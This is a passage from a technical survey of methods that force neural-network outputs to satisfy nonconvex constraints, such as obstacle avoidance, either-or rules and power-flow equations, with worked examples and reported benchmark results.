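The theorem also rules out a common way of proving universal approximation. Oh and colleagues' proof for SOC-Net relies on the layer leaving feasible targets unchanged and being Lipschitz, meaning that it increases distances by at most a constant factor. A Lipschitz layer is continuous, so by the theorem no layer for the round obstacle can have both properties.

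A continuous layer is still possible if it may change feasible raw outputs. It could treat the raw output (u₁, u₂) as a distance and an angle:

y = (1 + e^u₁) · (cos u₂, sin u₂)

This output is always feasible, and the layer can reach every point strictly outside the obstacle. However, it gives the same output for values of u₂ that differ by a full turn. For a convex set with an interior, *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proves that its layer matches raw outputs with interior points one to one, continuously in both directions. *HoP* (2025) constructs maps of this kind for star-shaped sets, including nonconvex ones. No such map exists between the whole plane and a region with a hole or separate pieces.

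Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, point out that earlier work with such maps covers only sets with the same topology as a ball. They instead train a network to send points of a ball into the allowed set, and test it on sets including shells between two spheres. Because the network is still continuous, if the set has two separate pieces, the network must either miss one of them or send some points of the ball into the gap. They report that close to 100 per cent of outputs were feasible on their optimisation problems, but do not claim a guarantee.

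### Averages of feasible outputs

The squared-error failure from the first section can occur even when most drivers pass on the same side. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the recorded answers, so if a share p of the drivers passes at 1.5 and the rest at −1.5, the best prediction is 3p − 1.5. With 80 per cent on the right, this is 0.9, which still hits the blockage. The prediction is feasible only if at least five-sixths of the drivers choose the same side.

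An enforcement layer makes the output feasible, but the loss is still lower for outputs nearer the mean. For an even split, the feasible outputs with the lowest average squared error are 1 and −1. The trained network would therefore pass at the very edge of the allowed region, although every recorded driver kept another half a metre away.

Averaging can also happen inside the network. Attention, the central component of transformers, returns a weighted average of a list of vectors. Kratsios and colleagues show that if the allowed set is nonconvex, this average may be infeasible even when every vector in the list is feasible. The same applies to an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks.

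This obstacle arises only when the recorded answers conflict for inputs that the network cannot distinguish. If every recorded driver passes on the right, the mean is feasible. If the choice of side depends on something in the input, the mean for each input can also be feasible, although the separate pieces are then a problem for a continuous network. A different loss can also help, such as one that trains the network to predict the probability of each side. Networks trained directly on an objective, as in the learned-solver benchmark, have no recorded answers to average, but their outputs can still end up in the worse of two pieces.

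### Finding a feasible output at all

So far, finding some feasible output has been easy. With yes-or-no decisions, it may not be. Suppose each output represents a switch, with 1 for on and −1 for off. The constraint yᵢ² = 1 enforces this. A rule such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off" then becomes a linear inequality:

y₁ + y₂ − y₃ ≥ −1

The left side is −3 if all three parts of the rule are false, and at least −1 otherwise. Deciding whether any setting of the switches satisfies a list of such rules is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. Fifty switches already have about 10¹⁵ settings. A layer that quickly returned a feasible output for every solvable list would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

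The difficulty comes entirely from the nonconvex constraint yᵢ² = 1. Replacing it with −1 ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 makes the set a polytope. Setting every output to 0 then satisfies all the rules, but 0 does not correspond to a switch position.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over a family of constraints, so individual nonconvex sets can still be easy to handle. For example, simple formulas give feasible points for |y| ≥ 1 and for the round obstacle. If the set is the same for every input, the designer can search for a feasible point once, before training. NP-hardness matters most when the constraints change with the input and the layer has to solve a new problem on each call.

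Even for easy sets, methods that work for convex constraints may fail to find a feasible point. Πnet splits its constraints into two simpler sets and alternates between them. Plain alternating projection can fail for the vehicle when the road runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so that only the left side has room. From a raw output of 0.4, projecting onto |y| ≥ 1 gives 1, and projecting onto the road gives 0.5. The method then alternates between 1 and 0.5 forever, although every point from −1.5 to −1 is feasible. Starting from −0.1, it reaches −1 in one step.

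*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of failure in networks that learn several classification tasks in turn. Learning the tasks this way amounts to projecting the weights onto one set per task. These sets are convex for linear models but not for deeper ones, where convergence to weights that suit all the tasks can fail with only four parameters and two tasks. Under regularity conditions, the weights are still guaranteed to converge if they start close enough to a solution.

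### What these obstacles do not rule out

A continuous network can still satisfy a nonconvex constraint. For example, the output y = 1 + e^u satisfies |y| ≥ 1 for every raw output u. It can never reach the left side, where y ≤ −1, but this doesn't matter if the vehicle should always pass on the right.

If the backbone is accurate, its raw outputs lie close to the allowed set, so the layer only needs to behave well there. The reach of a set measures how far from the set this good behaviour extends. It is the largest distance r such that every point less than r away from the set has a unique nearest point. Convex sets have infinite reach. The unit circle, the outside of the unit disc and the set |y| ≥ 1 all have reach 1. The L-shaped region has reach zero, because points just outside its inner corner can have two nearest points however close they are to it.

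If a set has positive reach r, projection onto it is continuous at distances below r. If two raw outputs are each at most d from the set, with d < r, projection increases the distance between them by a factor of at most r/(r − d). With r = 1, this factor is about 1.1 at d = 0.1 and 10 at d = 0.9.

If the target function is feasible and the backbone's error is at most d on every input, the raw outputs are within d of the set. If the set is also the same for every input, the corrected network is continuous. A low average test error does not establish this bound, because a few inputs may have much larger errors. For those inputs, an exact projection still returns a feasible output, but that output may jump as the input changes. An iterative method may not find a feasible output at all. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann guarantee convergence under nonlinear constraints only when the prediction starts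 close enough to the set.

The assumption also cannot hold if the task requires both pieces. A continuous backbone that follows a target from −1.5 to 1.5 has to cross 0, where its error is at least 1.5, which is more than the reach of the set.

Kratsios and colleagues avoid this problem by making the output random. Their network stores a list of feasible points and computes a probability for each one. Ordinary attention would return the weighted average of these points, but their version draws one at random, so the output is always feasible. With stored points at −1.5 and 1.5, equal weights would average to 0, but the random draw gives −1.5 or 1.5. As the input changes, the probabilities can shift gradually from one point to the other, so the distribution is continuous in the input even though individual outputs jump.

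They prove that this is enough for a constrained version of universal approximation. Let K be any closed and bounded set, convex or not, and let the target be a continuous function with values in K. For any ε > 0, there is a network of this kind whose outputs always lie in K and whose expected distance from the target is at most ε. A related theorem covers discontinuous targets, such as the best feasible decision for each input, but the error bound may fail on a small fraction of inputs.

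The theorem requires the hard set K to be the same for every input, and constraints that change with the input hold only approximately. Two calls with the same input can give different outputs, which may be unacceptable in a controller. The network also needs a stored point close to every value the target can take, and the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of K. Kratsios and colleagues propose an algorithm for training such a network, although Min and Azizan describe the work as primarily theoretical and without a training method. Kratsios and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated functions with outputs on a sphere, where it did better than an ordinary network and a standard transformer on a combined measure of error and distance from the sphere.

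For some curved sets, an average taken within the set can also replace the random draw. On the unit circle, the headings 10° and 50° average to 30°, which is also on the circle. Averaging their coordinates instead gives a point inside the circle, 0.94 from the centre. Averaging the headings works only if all the allowed headings lie within an arc of less than half the circle, because opposite headings have no unique average.

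### What a general method would need

A method for general nonconvex sets has to find a feasible point, which may require a search when the outputs include yes-or-no decisions. It also has to choose one piece without mixing it with the others. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) uses continuous weights instead of yes-or-no variables to select a piece. This makes the problem linear but allows mixtures, such as y = 0 from equal weights on −1 and 1, so a guarantee also requires showing that the final output lies in a single piece. Training needs usable gradients too. The slope of the loss at y = 1 gives no information about outputs at −1 or below, so the method needs another way to compare the pieces.

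## Restating a nonconvex requirement in a simpler form

A designer can sometimes avoid a general nonconvex method by rewriting the requirement so that an affine or convex layer can enforce it. The designer can limit a robot's control input instead of its position, change the variables, keep only a convex part of the allowed set, or bend a ball into the shape of the set, but each of these options involves a tradeoff.

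### From positions to control inputs

Suppose a network steers a robot around a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The allowed positions, p₁² + p₂² ≥ 1, form a nonconvex set. But the network outputs a control input u, such as a velocity, and at any one position the safe values of u can form a convex set.

The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state s that is non-negative only where the robot is safe. Here h = p₁² + p₂² − 1 works. If the robot starts with h ≥ 0, it stays safe as long as

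rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive α, because h then shrinks no faster than e^(−αt) and cannot become negative. The closer the robot is to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach.

Many machines have control-affine dynamics, ṡ = F(s) + G(s)u, where the state's rate of change is affine in u once s is fixed. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇h(s)·F(s) + ∇h(s)·G(s)u ≥ −αh(s)

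At a given state, everything here except u is a known number, so this is one affine inequality on the network's output.

If u is the velocity itself and α = 1, the inequality for the round obstacle is 2(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) ≥ −(p₁² + p₂² − 1). At p = (2, 0) this becomes u₁ ≥ −0.75, so the robot may approach the obstacle at up to 0.75 metres per second. At p = (1.1, 0) the limit drops to about 0.095 metres per second. If the backbone outputs u = (−2, 0.5) at p = (2, 0), the formula for a single inequality changes it to (−0.75, 0.5).

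The barrier condition is stricter than it needs to be to avoid a collision, since at (2, 0) this robot could briefly move much faster and still stop in time. It also depends only on the current state. If the target is straight behind the obstacle and the network always steers directly toward it, the layer slows the robot almost to a halt in front of the obstacle, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the target. Any continuous controller that depends only on position will have this problem from at least some starting points, because somewhere it has to switch between passing on the left and passing on the right.

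### HardNet's test with two obstacles

Min and Azizan tested HardNet-Aff on a simulated unicycle, a robot that can drive and turn but not slide sideways. The network outputs a linear and an angular acceleration, and the robot has to approach the origin without hitting either of two elliptical obstacles.

For an ellipse with centre (c₁, c₂) and radii r₁ and r₂, the obvious barrier function is

h_e = ((c₁ − q₁)/r₁)² + ((c₂ − q₂)/r₂)² − 1

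where q is the centre of the robot's body. However, h_e has relative degree 2, so the accelerations do not appear in its rate of change. Min and Azizan therefore use h = ḣ_e + κh_e, with κ > 0. Keeping h ≥ 0 limits the approach speed according to the remaining clearance, much like the speed-dependent buffer in POLICEd RL, and the rate of change of h depends on both accelerations. The method needs h ≥ 0 at the start, which holds here because the robot starts at rest outside the obstacles.

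The policy adds a network's output to a nominal controller designed without considering the obstacles. Training minimised an objective that penalises distance from the origin heavily and acceleration lightly, over 1,000 random starting points and 50 time steps of 0.02 seconds. The conventional baseline, CBF-QP, has no network. At each state, it solves a quadratic program to find, among the control inputs that satisfy the barrier conditions, the one closest to the nominal input. The table shows violations accumulated over each trajectory.

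| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Largest violation | Mean violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | 948 | 0 | 0 | 579 | – |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 118.9 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 638 |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 370 |

HardNet-Aff's cost was 45 per cent lower than CBF-QP's. Both satisfied the same conditions, so the difference comes from training HardNet-Aff on whole trajectories, whereas CBF-QP only stays close to the nominal controller. The penalised network and DC3 had costs about 7 per cent lower than HardNet-Aff's. Both broke the barrier conditions, but they still appear to clear the obstacles in the trajectories Min and Azizan plotted.

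For the guarantee to hold, the designer has to know F and G, which POLICEd RL does not require. If the real robot brakes less sharply than the model predicts, the layer enforces the wrong inequality. The derivation also assumes continuous time, so a controller that holds each command for 0.02 seconds needs extra margin.

The barrier function must also be valid, meaning that at every safe state some available control input satisfies the condition. Suppose a current pushes the point robot towards the obstacle at 1 metre per second. At the obstacle's edge, the robot must drive away from it at 1 metre per second or more. If its motor can only manage 0.5, no available input satisfies the condition.

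With several barrier functions, one input has to satisfy all the conditions at once. HardNet-Aff also requires the constraint rows to be linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs. Two obstacles already give two rows for two outputs, so no rows can be added to limit the accelerations themselves. For round obstacles, the two rows become dependent whenever the robot's centre is on the line through the obstacles' centres, for example while it drives between them. The test showed no violations, but a designer should check such states separately.

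### Changing the variables

Some constraints are nonconvex only in the variables the designer happened to choose. Suppose a network sets the voltage y₁ and the current y₂ of a heater that must draw a power x. The constraint y₁y₂ = x is nonconvex. With x = 4, the outputs (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both feasible, but their midpoint (2.5, 2.5) draws 6.25. Since all three quantities are positive, the designer can take logarithms:

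ln y₁ + ln y₂ = ln x

In terms of the new outputs z₁ = ln y₁ and z₂ = ln y₂, the power requirement y₁y₂ = 4 becomes z₁ + z₂ = ln 4. This is affine, so the methods for affine equalities apply. If the raw output corresponds to y = (2, 3), the power is 6 instead of 4. Projection subtracts half of ln 1.5 from each logarithm, which gives y ≈ (1.63, 2.45) and a power of exactly 4 before rounding.

ACnet, which Beucler and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this idea. As Min and Azizan describe it, ACnet makes nonlinear equalities affine by redefining the inputs and outputs, then predicts some of the new outputs and solves for the rest. It handles only equalities, and at most as many as there are outputs.

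The new variables change what counts as a small correction. In the example, projection scales both outputs by the same factor, so it changes the larger one more. The new variables can also make a simple constraint difficult. If the voltage and current also had to satisfy y₁ + y₂ = 5, the logarithms would turn this affine constraint into e^z₁ + e^z₂ = 5, which is nonconvex.

The change must also be reversible. On the unit circle, y₁² + y₂² = 1, the squares of the outputs satisfy an affine equation, but they do not determine the outputs' signs. Always taking the positive roots leaves only a quarter of the circle. Adding a separate output for each sign would recover the whole circle, but each sign would be a discrete choice between positive and negative.

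*GridSFM* (2026), a model for AC optimal power flow, includes a change of variables that works for any continuous constraints. The method adds an output s that must be at least as large as the constraint violation. For the vehicle that must keep |y| ≥ 1, this means s ≥ max(0, 1 − |y|). The allowed pairs (y, s) still form a nonconvex set, because (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are allowed but their midpoint (0, 0) is not. Replacing s with t = s − max(0, 1 − |y|) leaves only the condition t ≥ 0, which is convex.

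But the pair (0, 1) is allowed too. The vehicle then hits the blockage, and s correctly gives the violation as one metre. Such a layer guarantees an upper bound on the violation. The original constraint holds only if s is zero, and the designer must encourage that by other means, such as a penalty.

### Keeping one convex part

The most direct approach is to restrict the allowed outputs to a convex subset. For the vehicle, the designer can require y ≥ 1, so that it always passes on the right. Every method for convex constraints then applies, and its guarantee also covers the original constraint, because every output in the subset satisfies it.

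For the round obstacle, a half-plane such as y₂ ≥ 1 touches the obstacle without overlapping it. The designer can also construct a half-plane from any known feasible point c. The function |y|² − 1 is convex, so its linear approximation at c never exceeds it. Wherever the approximation is non-negative, the function is too. This gives the condition

c·y ≥ (|c|² + 1)/2

With c = (2, 0), the linear constraint becomes y₁ ≥ 1.25. For an obstacle, the region this constraint defines lies inside the allowed set, so any output that satisfies it is safe. Convex-SKM-Net uses the same kind of approximation, but its linear constraint defines a region that contains the allowed set.

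The simpler requirement can exclude good solutions. In a square of side 4 around the obstacle, y₂ ≥ 1 keeps only 31 per cent of the allowed area. A layer that enforces it moves (1.2, 0.3) to (1.2, 1), although the first point already met the original requirement. The simpler requirement can also have no solutions when the original has some. If the road runs from −1.5 to 0.5, no point on it satisfies y ≥ 1, although the left side is open.

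Choosing the half-plane separately for each input recovers some of these solutions. If the half-plane is always on the same side of the obstacle as the raw output, the layer becomes ordinary projection onto the outside of the obstacle, which jumps when the raw output crosses the obstacle's centre. A separate rule can instead choose the side from the input. A poor choice then makes the path longer but not unsafe, as long as the chosen region is not empty.

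Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, use inner regions to limit the contact force of a robot that assembles parts. The force a command produces depends on the controller's gains, its motion and its previous command. This force is affine in the command only while the controller's position-error limit is inactive, so their layer, CAP, keeps commands in the range where that holds. CAP also replaces the ball of allowed forces with a box inside it. The ball is already convex, but with a box the layer only has to clip each coordinate to an interval.

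The box excludes some forces that the ball allows. If all three axes get the same share, the box fills 37 per cent of the ball's volume. For inserting a peg under a limit of 5 newtons, Bagci and colleagues reserve 0.784 newtons for the difference between modelled and measured force. That leaves 4.216 newtons in total, but an equal split allows only 2.43 newtons along any one axis.

Even so, the robot completed the task within the force limit in 97.6 per cent of peg insertions, 92.4 per cent of gear-meshing trials and 89.9 per cent of nut-threading trials. Training with the layer, rather than adding it only at evaluation, raised this rate by 37.8 percentage points for gears and 42.3 for nuts. The bound on the modelled force holds only when the intervals for each axis overlap. When they don't, CAP applies them in a fixed order of priority and returns a command that may violate some of them.

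### Rays in star-shaped sets

A designer can also keep the whole set if it has a suitable shape. The argument behind ray layers such as Konstantinov and Utkin's also holds for star-shaped sets. *HoP* uses this by letting the network choose a direction d and a fraction ρ between 0 and 1. If R(d) is the distance from the anchor u₀ to the boundary in that direction, the output is

y = u₀ + ρ · R(d) · d

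In the L-shaped region from the previous section, with the anchor at (0.5, 0.5), a direction of 45° leads to the inner corner (1, 1), and ρ = 0.5 gives (0.75, 0.75). The anchor has to lie in the square where the L's two rectangles overlap, because from any other point, some straight lines to the ends of the arms leave the region. It should also not lie on the edge of that square. From (1, 0.5), a ray straight up reaches (1, 2), but a ray tilted slightly to the right leaves the region at a height of 1, so a slight change in direction would make the output jump.

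Polar coordinates also cause numerical instability near the anchor, where the direction is undefined. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* lists this as a weakness of HoP.

### Learning a map from a ball

If no point can see the whole set, straight rays are not enough, but curved ones may be. Liang, Chen and Low (2024), in *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, train a second network, Φ, to deform a ball into the allowed set. Φ is invertible and continuous in both directions, which makes it a homeomorphism. The method applies it after the main network has made its prediction:

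1. If the raw output y is feasible, keep it.
2. Otherwise, compute z = Φ⁻¹(y), the corresponding point in the ball's space.
3. Search by bisection for a large α between 0 and 1 such that Φ(αz) is feasible. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and test its midpoint. If the result is feasible, make the midpoint the new lower end, and otherwise the new upper end.
4. After a fixed number of tests, return Φ(αz) with α at the lower end.

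The points αz lie on a straight line from z to the centre of the ball. Φ maps this line to a curve from the infeasible raw output to Φ(0), which should be inside the allowed set.

For example, let Φ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₁² + 0.1z₂). This maps the unit disc to a thin curved region along the parabola y₂ = y₁². No point in the region can be joined to both tips by straight segments that stay inside it. For the infeasible output (0.6, 0.56), the inverse gives z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = (0.56 − 0.36)/0.1 = 2. The search finds that α = 0.5 is infeasible and that 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875 are feasible. After these five tests, it returns about (0.28, 0.17).

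This point is feasible but 0.50 away from the raw output, whereas the nearest feasible point is about 0.08 away. The map's distortion causes this gap. Distortion is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the map stretches distances, and here it is at least 10 because Φ squeezes the disc tenfold in one direction. Training therefore penalises distortion, along with infeasible points in the ball's image, and rewards a large image, all without solved examples. Φ also takes the problem's input, so one network handles constraint sets that change with the input.

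Liang and colleagues bound the final error. Suppose the raw output is within ε of the optimum y*, Φ reproduces the set's boundary to within δ, and D is the distortion. After k tests on a set of diameter w, the returned output ŷ satisfies

‖ŷ − y*‖ ≤ ε + D · (2δ + ε + 2⁻ᵏ(w + ε))

With D = 10, ε = 0.01, a perfect map and many tests, the bound is 0.11. Even an imperfect map Φ guarantees feasibility if it sends the centre of the ball to a feasible point, because the lower end of the search then starts feasible and stays feasible.

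They tested the method on AC optimal power flow with grids of 30, 57 and 118 nodes. The network predicted some variables, and a numerical method solved the power-flow equations for the rest. The table shows results for networks trained on solved examples. The last three columns cover only the outputs that needed correcting, and the speed-up is relative to a conventional solver.

| Grid | Feasible before correction | Feasible after DC3's correction | Feasible after homeomorphic projection | Cost error, projection by a solver | Cost error, homeomorphic projection | Speed-up, homeomorphic projection |
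|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | 77.7% | 78.6% | 100% | 0.29% | 0.28% | 108 times |
| 57 nodes | 95.1% | 96.5% | 100% | 0.37% | 0.43% | 41 times |
| 118 nodes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 100% | 0.59% | 2.44% | 23 times |

Projection by a solver also made every output feasible, but it was only about twice as fast as solving the original problem. The speed comparison somewhat favours the networks because they ran on a GPU and the solvers on a CPU. On the largest grid, homeomorphic projection raised the cost noticeably.

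The perfect feasibility scores come from tests, so they don't guarantee feasibility for every input. Liang and colleagues prove that the centre is feasible for every input if it is feasible, with enough clearance, on a sufficiently dense set of training inputs. But the smallest grid has 60 input values, and sampling each at just two levels would require about 10¹⁸ training inputs. The program can instead check the centre on each call and switch to a fallback if it is infeasible.

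### Where the deformation fails

No homeomorphism turns a ball into a ring or into two separate regions. For a ring, Liang and colleagues write that Φ either stretches the ball almost all the way round, with enormous distortion, or covers only part of the ring. The output is still feasible if the centre is, but the correction can be large.

Suppose the vehicle must keep 1 ≤ |y| ≤ 3 and Φ covers only the right side, with its centre at 2. A raw output of −1.2 is feasible, so the method keeps it. But it moves −0.9 to 1, a correction of 1.9 metres, even though −1 is feasible and only 0.1 metres away. Liang and colleagues suggest learning several maps, one for each ball-like part. The designer then needs a way to choose between the maps.

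Liang and Chen (2025), in *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Optimization*, do not use the map. Their second network predicts a point well inside the allowed set for each input, and the bisection searches along the straight segment from that point to the raw output. The set only has to be closed and bounded and have an interior, so it no longer has to resemble a ball. They report that every output was feasible and that the method was up to 10,000 times as fast as conventional projection.

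The straight segment may leave the set and re-enter it, but the search always keeps a feasible lower end. In the ring 1 ≤ |y| ≤ 2, with the interior point at (1.5, 0), the search moves the raw output (−0.9, 0) to (1, 0), on the far side of the hole. If the set has separate pieces, a continuous network may also be unable to predict the interior point. For example, if only the left side of the road is open for x < 0 and only the right side for x > 0, the interior point has to jump from left to right at x = 0.

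## Enforcing either-or rules: unions of polyhedra

Restricting a network to one side of an obstacle excludes valid outputs on the other side. A designer can keep every piece of the allowed set if affine inequalities describe each one. The set is then a union of polyhedra, which several types of layer can enforce exactly.

### From rules to polyhedra

These sets usually come from rules that join linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "if-then". "And" intersects two regions, "or" unites them, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, enforce such rules on synthetic data. In a medical dataset, for example, a patient who smokes more than zero packs of cigarettes a day must also count as a smoker:

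packs ≤ 0 or smoker = 1

A record with 0 packs and smoker = 0 satisfies this rule, and so does one with 2 packs and smoker = 1. Their midpoint, 1 pack and smoker = 0.5, does not, so the set is nonconvex. Such a set can also be disconnected, as in the vehicle example, where y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1.

*DisjunctiveNet* includes a proof that every such formula describes a finite union of polyhedra. If the outputs are bounded, these unions are as expressive as mixed-integer linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, y lies in [0, 3] or [7, 10] exactly when

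7δ ≤ y ≤ 3 + 7δ, with δ = 0 or 1

Such rules can therefore encode 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem described earlier.

Either-or rules have two standard forms. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) lists the rules, all of which must hold, with the alternatives for each. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) lists the polyhedra, one for each way of picking one alternative from every rule. Ten rules with two alternatives each have 20 alternatives in CNF but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 polyhedra in DNF, and every method has to deal with this growth.

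### One branch for each polyhedron

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, give the network a separate output branch for each polyhedron in the DNF. For the rule y ≥ 2 or y ≤ −2, the two branches turn the raw output u into

g(u) + 2 and −g(−u) − 2

where g(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ) is always positive. With u = 0, they return about 2.69 and −2.69. Both are feasible, and the network also learns a probability for each branch. Training weights each branch's loss by its probability, so it never averages the outputs themselves. It also compares the pieces directly.

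One test of MultiplexNet used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as trees. The network had to give one group at least a fixed share of the total probability. A plain network did this for 84 per cent of images and one trained with a penalty for breaking the rule did so for 86 per cent, while MultiplexNet always did. MultiplexNet identified the right group slightly more often than the plain network (85.4 against 84.0 per cent) and the right class slightly less often (74.4 against 75.0 per cent).

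MultiplexNet needs the full DNF, which Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge can be exponentially long. According to *DisjunctiveNet*, it also cannot handle rules that change with the input.

*ShardNet* removes the second restriction. A classifier takes the input and the raw output and estimates the distance to each polyhedron. The layer then uses HardNet-Cvx to project the raw output onto the polyhedron with the smallest estimated distance. A wrong estimate can make the correction larger than necessary, but the output is still feasible as long as the chosen polyhedron is not empty. In tests on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the network controls, the controllers stayed safe everywhere in the verified sets. Their objective loss was about a third that of an earlier method that repairs unsafe networks.

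### Rules about yes-or-no outputs

When all the outputs are yes-or-no labels, a network can avoid listing the polyhedra. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, multiply the network's probability for each combination of labels by 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and by 0 if it does not. They then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

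p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and the network independently gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "animal" 0.5. The forbidden combination, a cat that is not an animal, starts with a probability of 0.3. Setting it to zero leaves a total of Z = 0.7. Dividing by Z raises "cat and animal" from 0.3 to 0.43 and each of the other two combinations from 0.2 to 0.29.

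With many labels, adding up all the combinations one by one would take too long, so the layer represents q and c as circuits, which are networks of sums and products that reuse shared parts of the calculation. If the two circuits have compatible structures, the time to compute Z is proportional to the product of their sizes. The circuit for c can still be very large for some rules.

One test was to find the lowest-weight path across a 12 × 12 Warcraft II map. Ahmed and colleagues note that a DNF of this problem would have trillions of terms. Their layer always produced a connected path, and 78 per cent of its paths exactly matched the correct one. An ordinary output layer produced valid paths for 57 per cent of maps and exact matches for 55 per cent. Adding a penalty raised these figures only to 61 and 59 per cent.

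In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to continuous outputs. They define a probability density on a union of polyhedra and compute the rescaling factor exactly by symbolic integration. The user has to draw a sample or take a likely point, because the mean can fall in a gap between the polyhedra.

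### Correcting one value at a time

Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) extends the entry-by-entry method for synthetic tables to either-or rules, without listing the polyhedra. It still corrects the outputs in a fixed order, but the allowed values for each output can form several intervals. The layer moves an infeasible value to the nearest endpoint. But the earlier values may leave no valid value for a later output.

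Their main example has five variables. The last, x₅, must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it is greater than x₂, it must also be at least x₃. This gives three constraints:

- x₅ ≥ x₁
- x₅ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃
- x₅ ≤ x₄

Before training, DRL works out which values of the first four variables allow a valid x₅. The first and third constraints together require x₁ ≤ x₄. Combining the first and second gives "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃", and combining that with the third gives "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄". The two resulting conditions don't involve x₅ and only bound x₄ from below, so a suitable x₄ exists for any values of the first three variables. The procedure generalises Fourier–Motzkin elimination, the classical way to remove variables from a system of linear inequalities.

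Suppose the raw output is (1, 3, 6, 8, 4). The first four values satisfy their conditions, so x₅ must lie in [1, 3] or [6, 8]. The raw value 4 is closer to 3 than to 6, so DRL returns (1, 3, 6, 8, 3). If the raw value were 4.6, DRL would change it to 6, so the result can jump from one piece to another, as it can in ordinary projection.

The elimination matters for a raw output such as (4, 3, 6, 5, 5). If x₄ stayed at 5, x₅ would have to lie between 4 and 5 but outside the gap from 3 to 6, which is impossible. The conditions computed in advance require x₄ ≥ 6 here, so DRL raises x₄ to 6. x₅ must then also be 6, which gives (4, 3, 6, 6, 6).

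Lowering x₃ from 6 to 5 would be a smaller correction. It gives (4, 3, 5, 5, 5), which is feasible and changes only one value. DRL would have found it if x₃ had come last in the order. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the layer always returns a feasible output if one exists, and that it moves each value as little as possible given the values before it. The total correction may still be larger than necessary. Because the result depends on the order, a designer can express a preference by putting the least important values last.

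Elimination can take a lot of computation. If a variable has ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds, combining every pair gives 100 new inequalities, and the next elimination starts from these. With either-or rules, the new constraints can also contain more alternatives than the old ones. The number of constraints can therefore grow faster than any polynomial, although elimination happens only once, before training.

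### How often generators break the rules

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested DRL with five generators of synthetic tables on five datasets, each with 12 to 18 rules. Without DRL, more than half of the generated data points broke at least one rule in 13 of the 25 combinations, and every data point did in five of them. With DRL, no data point broke a rule. But many of the violations without DRL involved ordinary linear inequalities, which the original entry-by-entry method could already enforce. In six combinations, more than half of the data points broke an either-or rule.

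Discarding samples that violate the constraints is a poor alternative to DRL when many of them do. On the house-price data, this approach produced no usable samples in 24 hours. On the other datasets, it took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, while DRL took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds.

They also trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real data. DRL raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in 19 of 20 cases. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, from 0.04 to 0.25, which is still poor. DRL had a higher F1 score than the earlier linear-only layer in 13 of 20 cases, and the two layers did not differ significantly on two other measures. Enforcing the either-or rules guarantees more, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from enforcing the linear rules.

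The order of the variables made no clear difference to accuracy. DRL's result for each combination is the best from three orders, one random and two based on how well the generator reproduced each column. The random order was best in 12 of the 25 combinations. This selection gives DRL a slight advantage over the unconstrained generators, whose results were not selected this way.

DRL places every corrected value exactly on a boundary, so a generator that often breaks a rule produces many data points that only just satisfy it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) describes an alternative for plain linear inequalities. The generator produces free coordinates, and the layer converts them into values within the allowed bounds.

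### Turning the union into a linear programme

*DisjunctiveNet* corrects all the outputs together, so its result does not depend on the order in which they are corrected. It looks for the feasible point that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. Replacing the allowed set with its convex hull does not work, because the hull of [0, 3] ∪ [7, 10] is [0, 10], and a raw output of 4.5, which is not allowed, would pass unchanged.

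The solution is to add the distance as an extra coordinate, η, before taking the hull. For the raw output 4.5, η must satisfy η ≥ |y − 4.5|. The lowest point over the first interval is (3, 1.5), and the lowest over the second is (7, 2.5). The convex hull fills the gap between the intervals, but its lower edge there is the straight line joining these two points, so the lowest point of the hull is (3, 1.5) and the layer returns 3.

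The layer finds this point with a linear programme, which gives each interval its own copy of the variables and a weight λ. For a raw output ŷ, it minimises η₁ + η₂ subject to

- 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 3λ₁ and 7λ₂ ≤ y₂ ≤ 10λ₂
- η₁ ≥ |y₁ − λ₁ŷ| and η₂ ≥ |y₂ − λ₂ŷ|
- λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, with both weights non-negative

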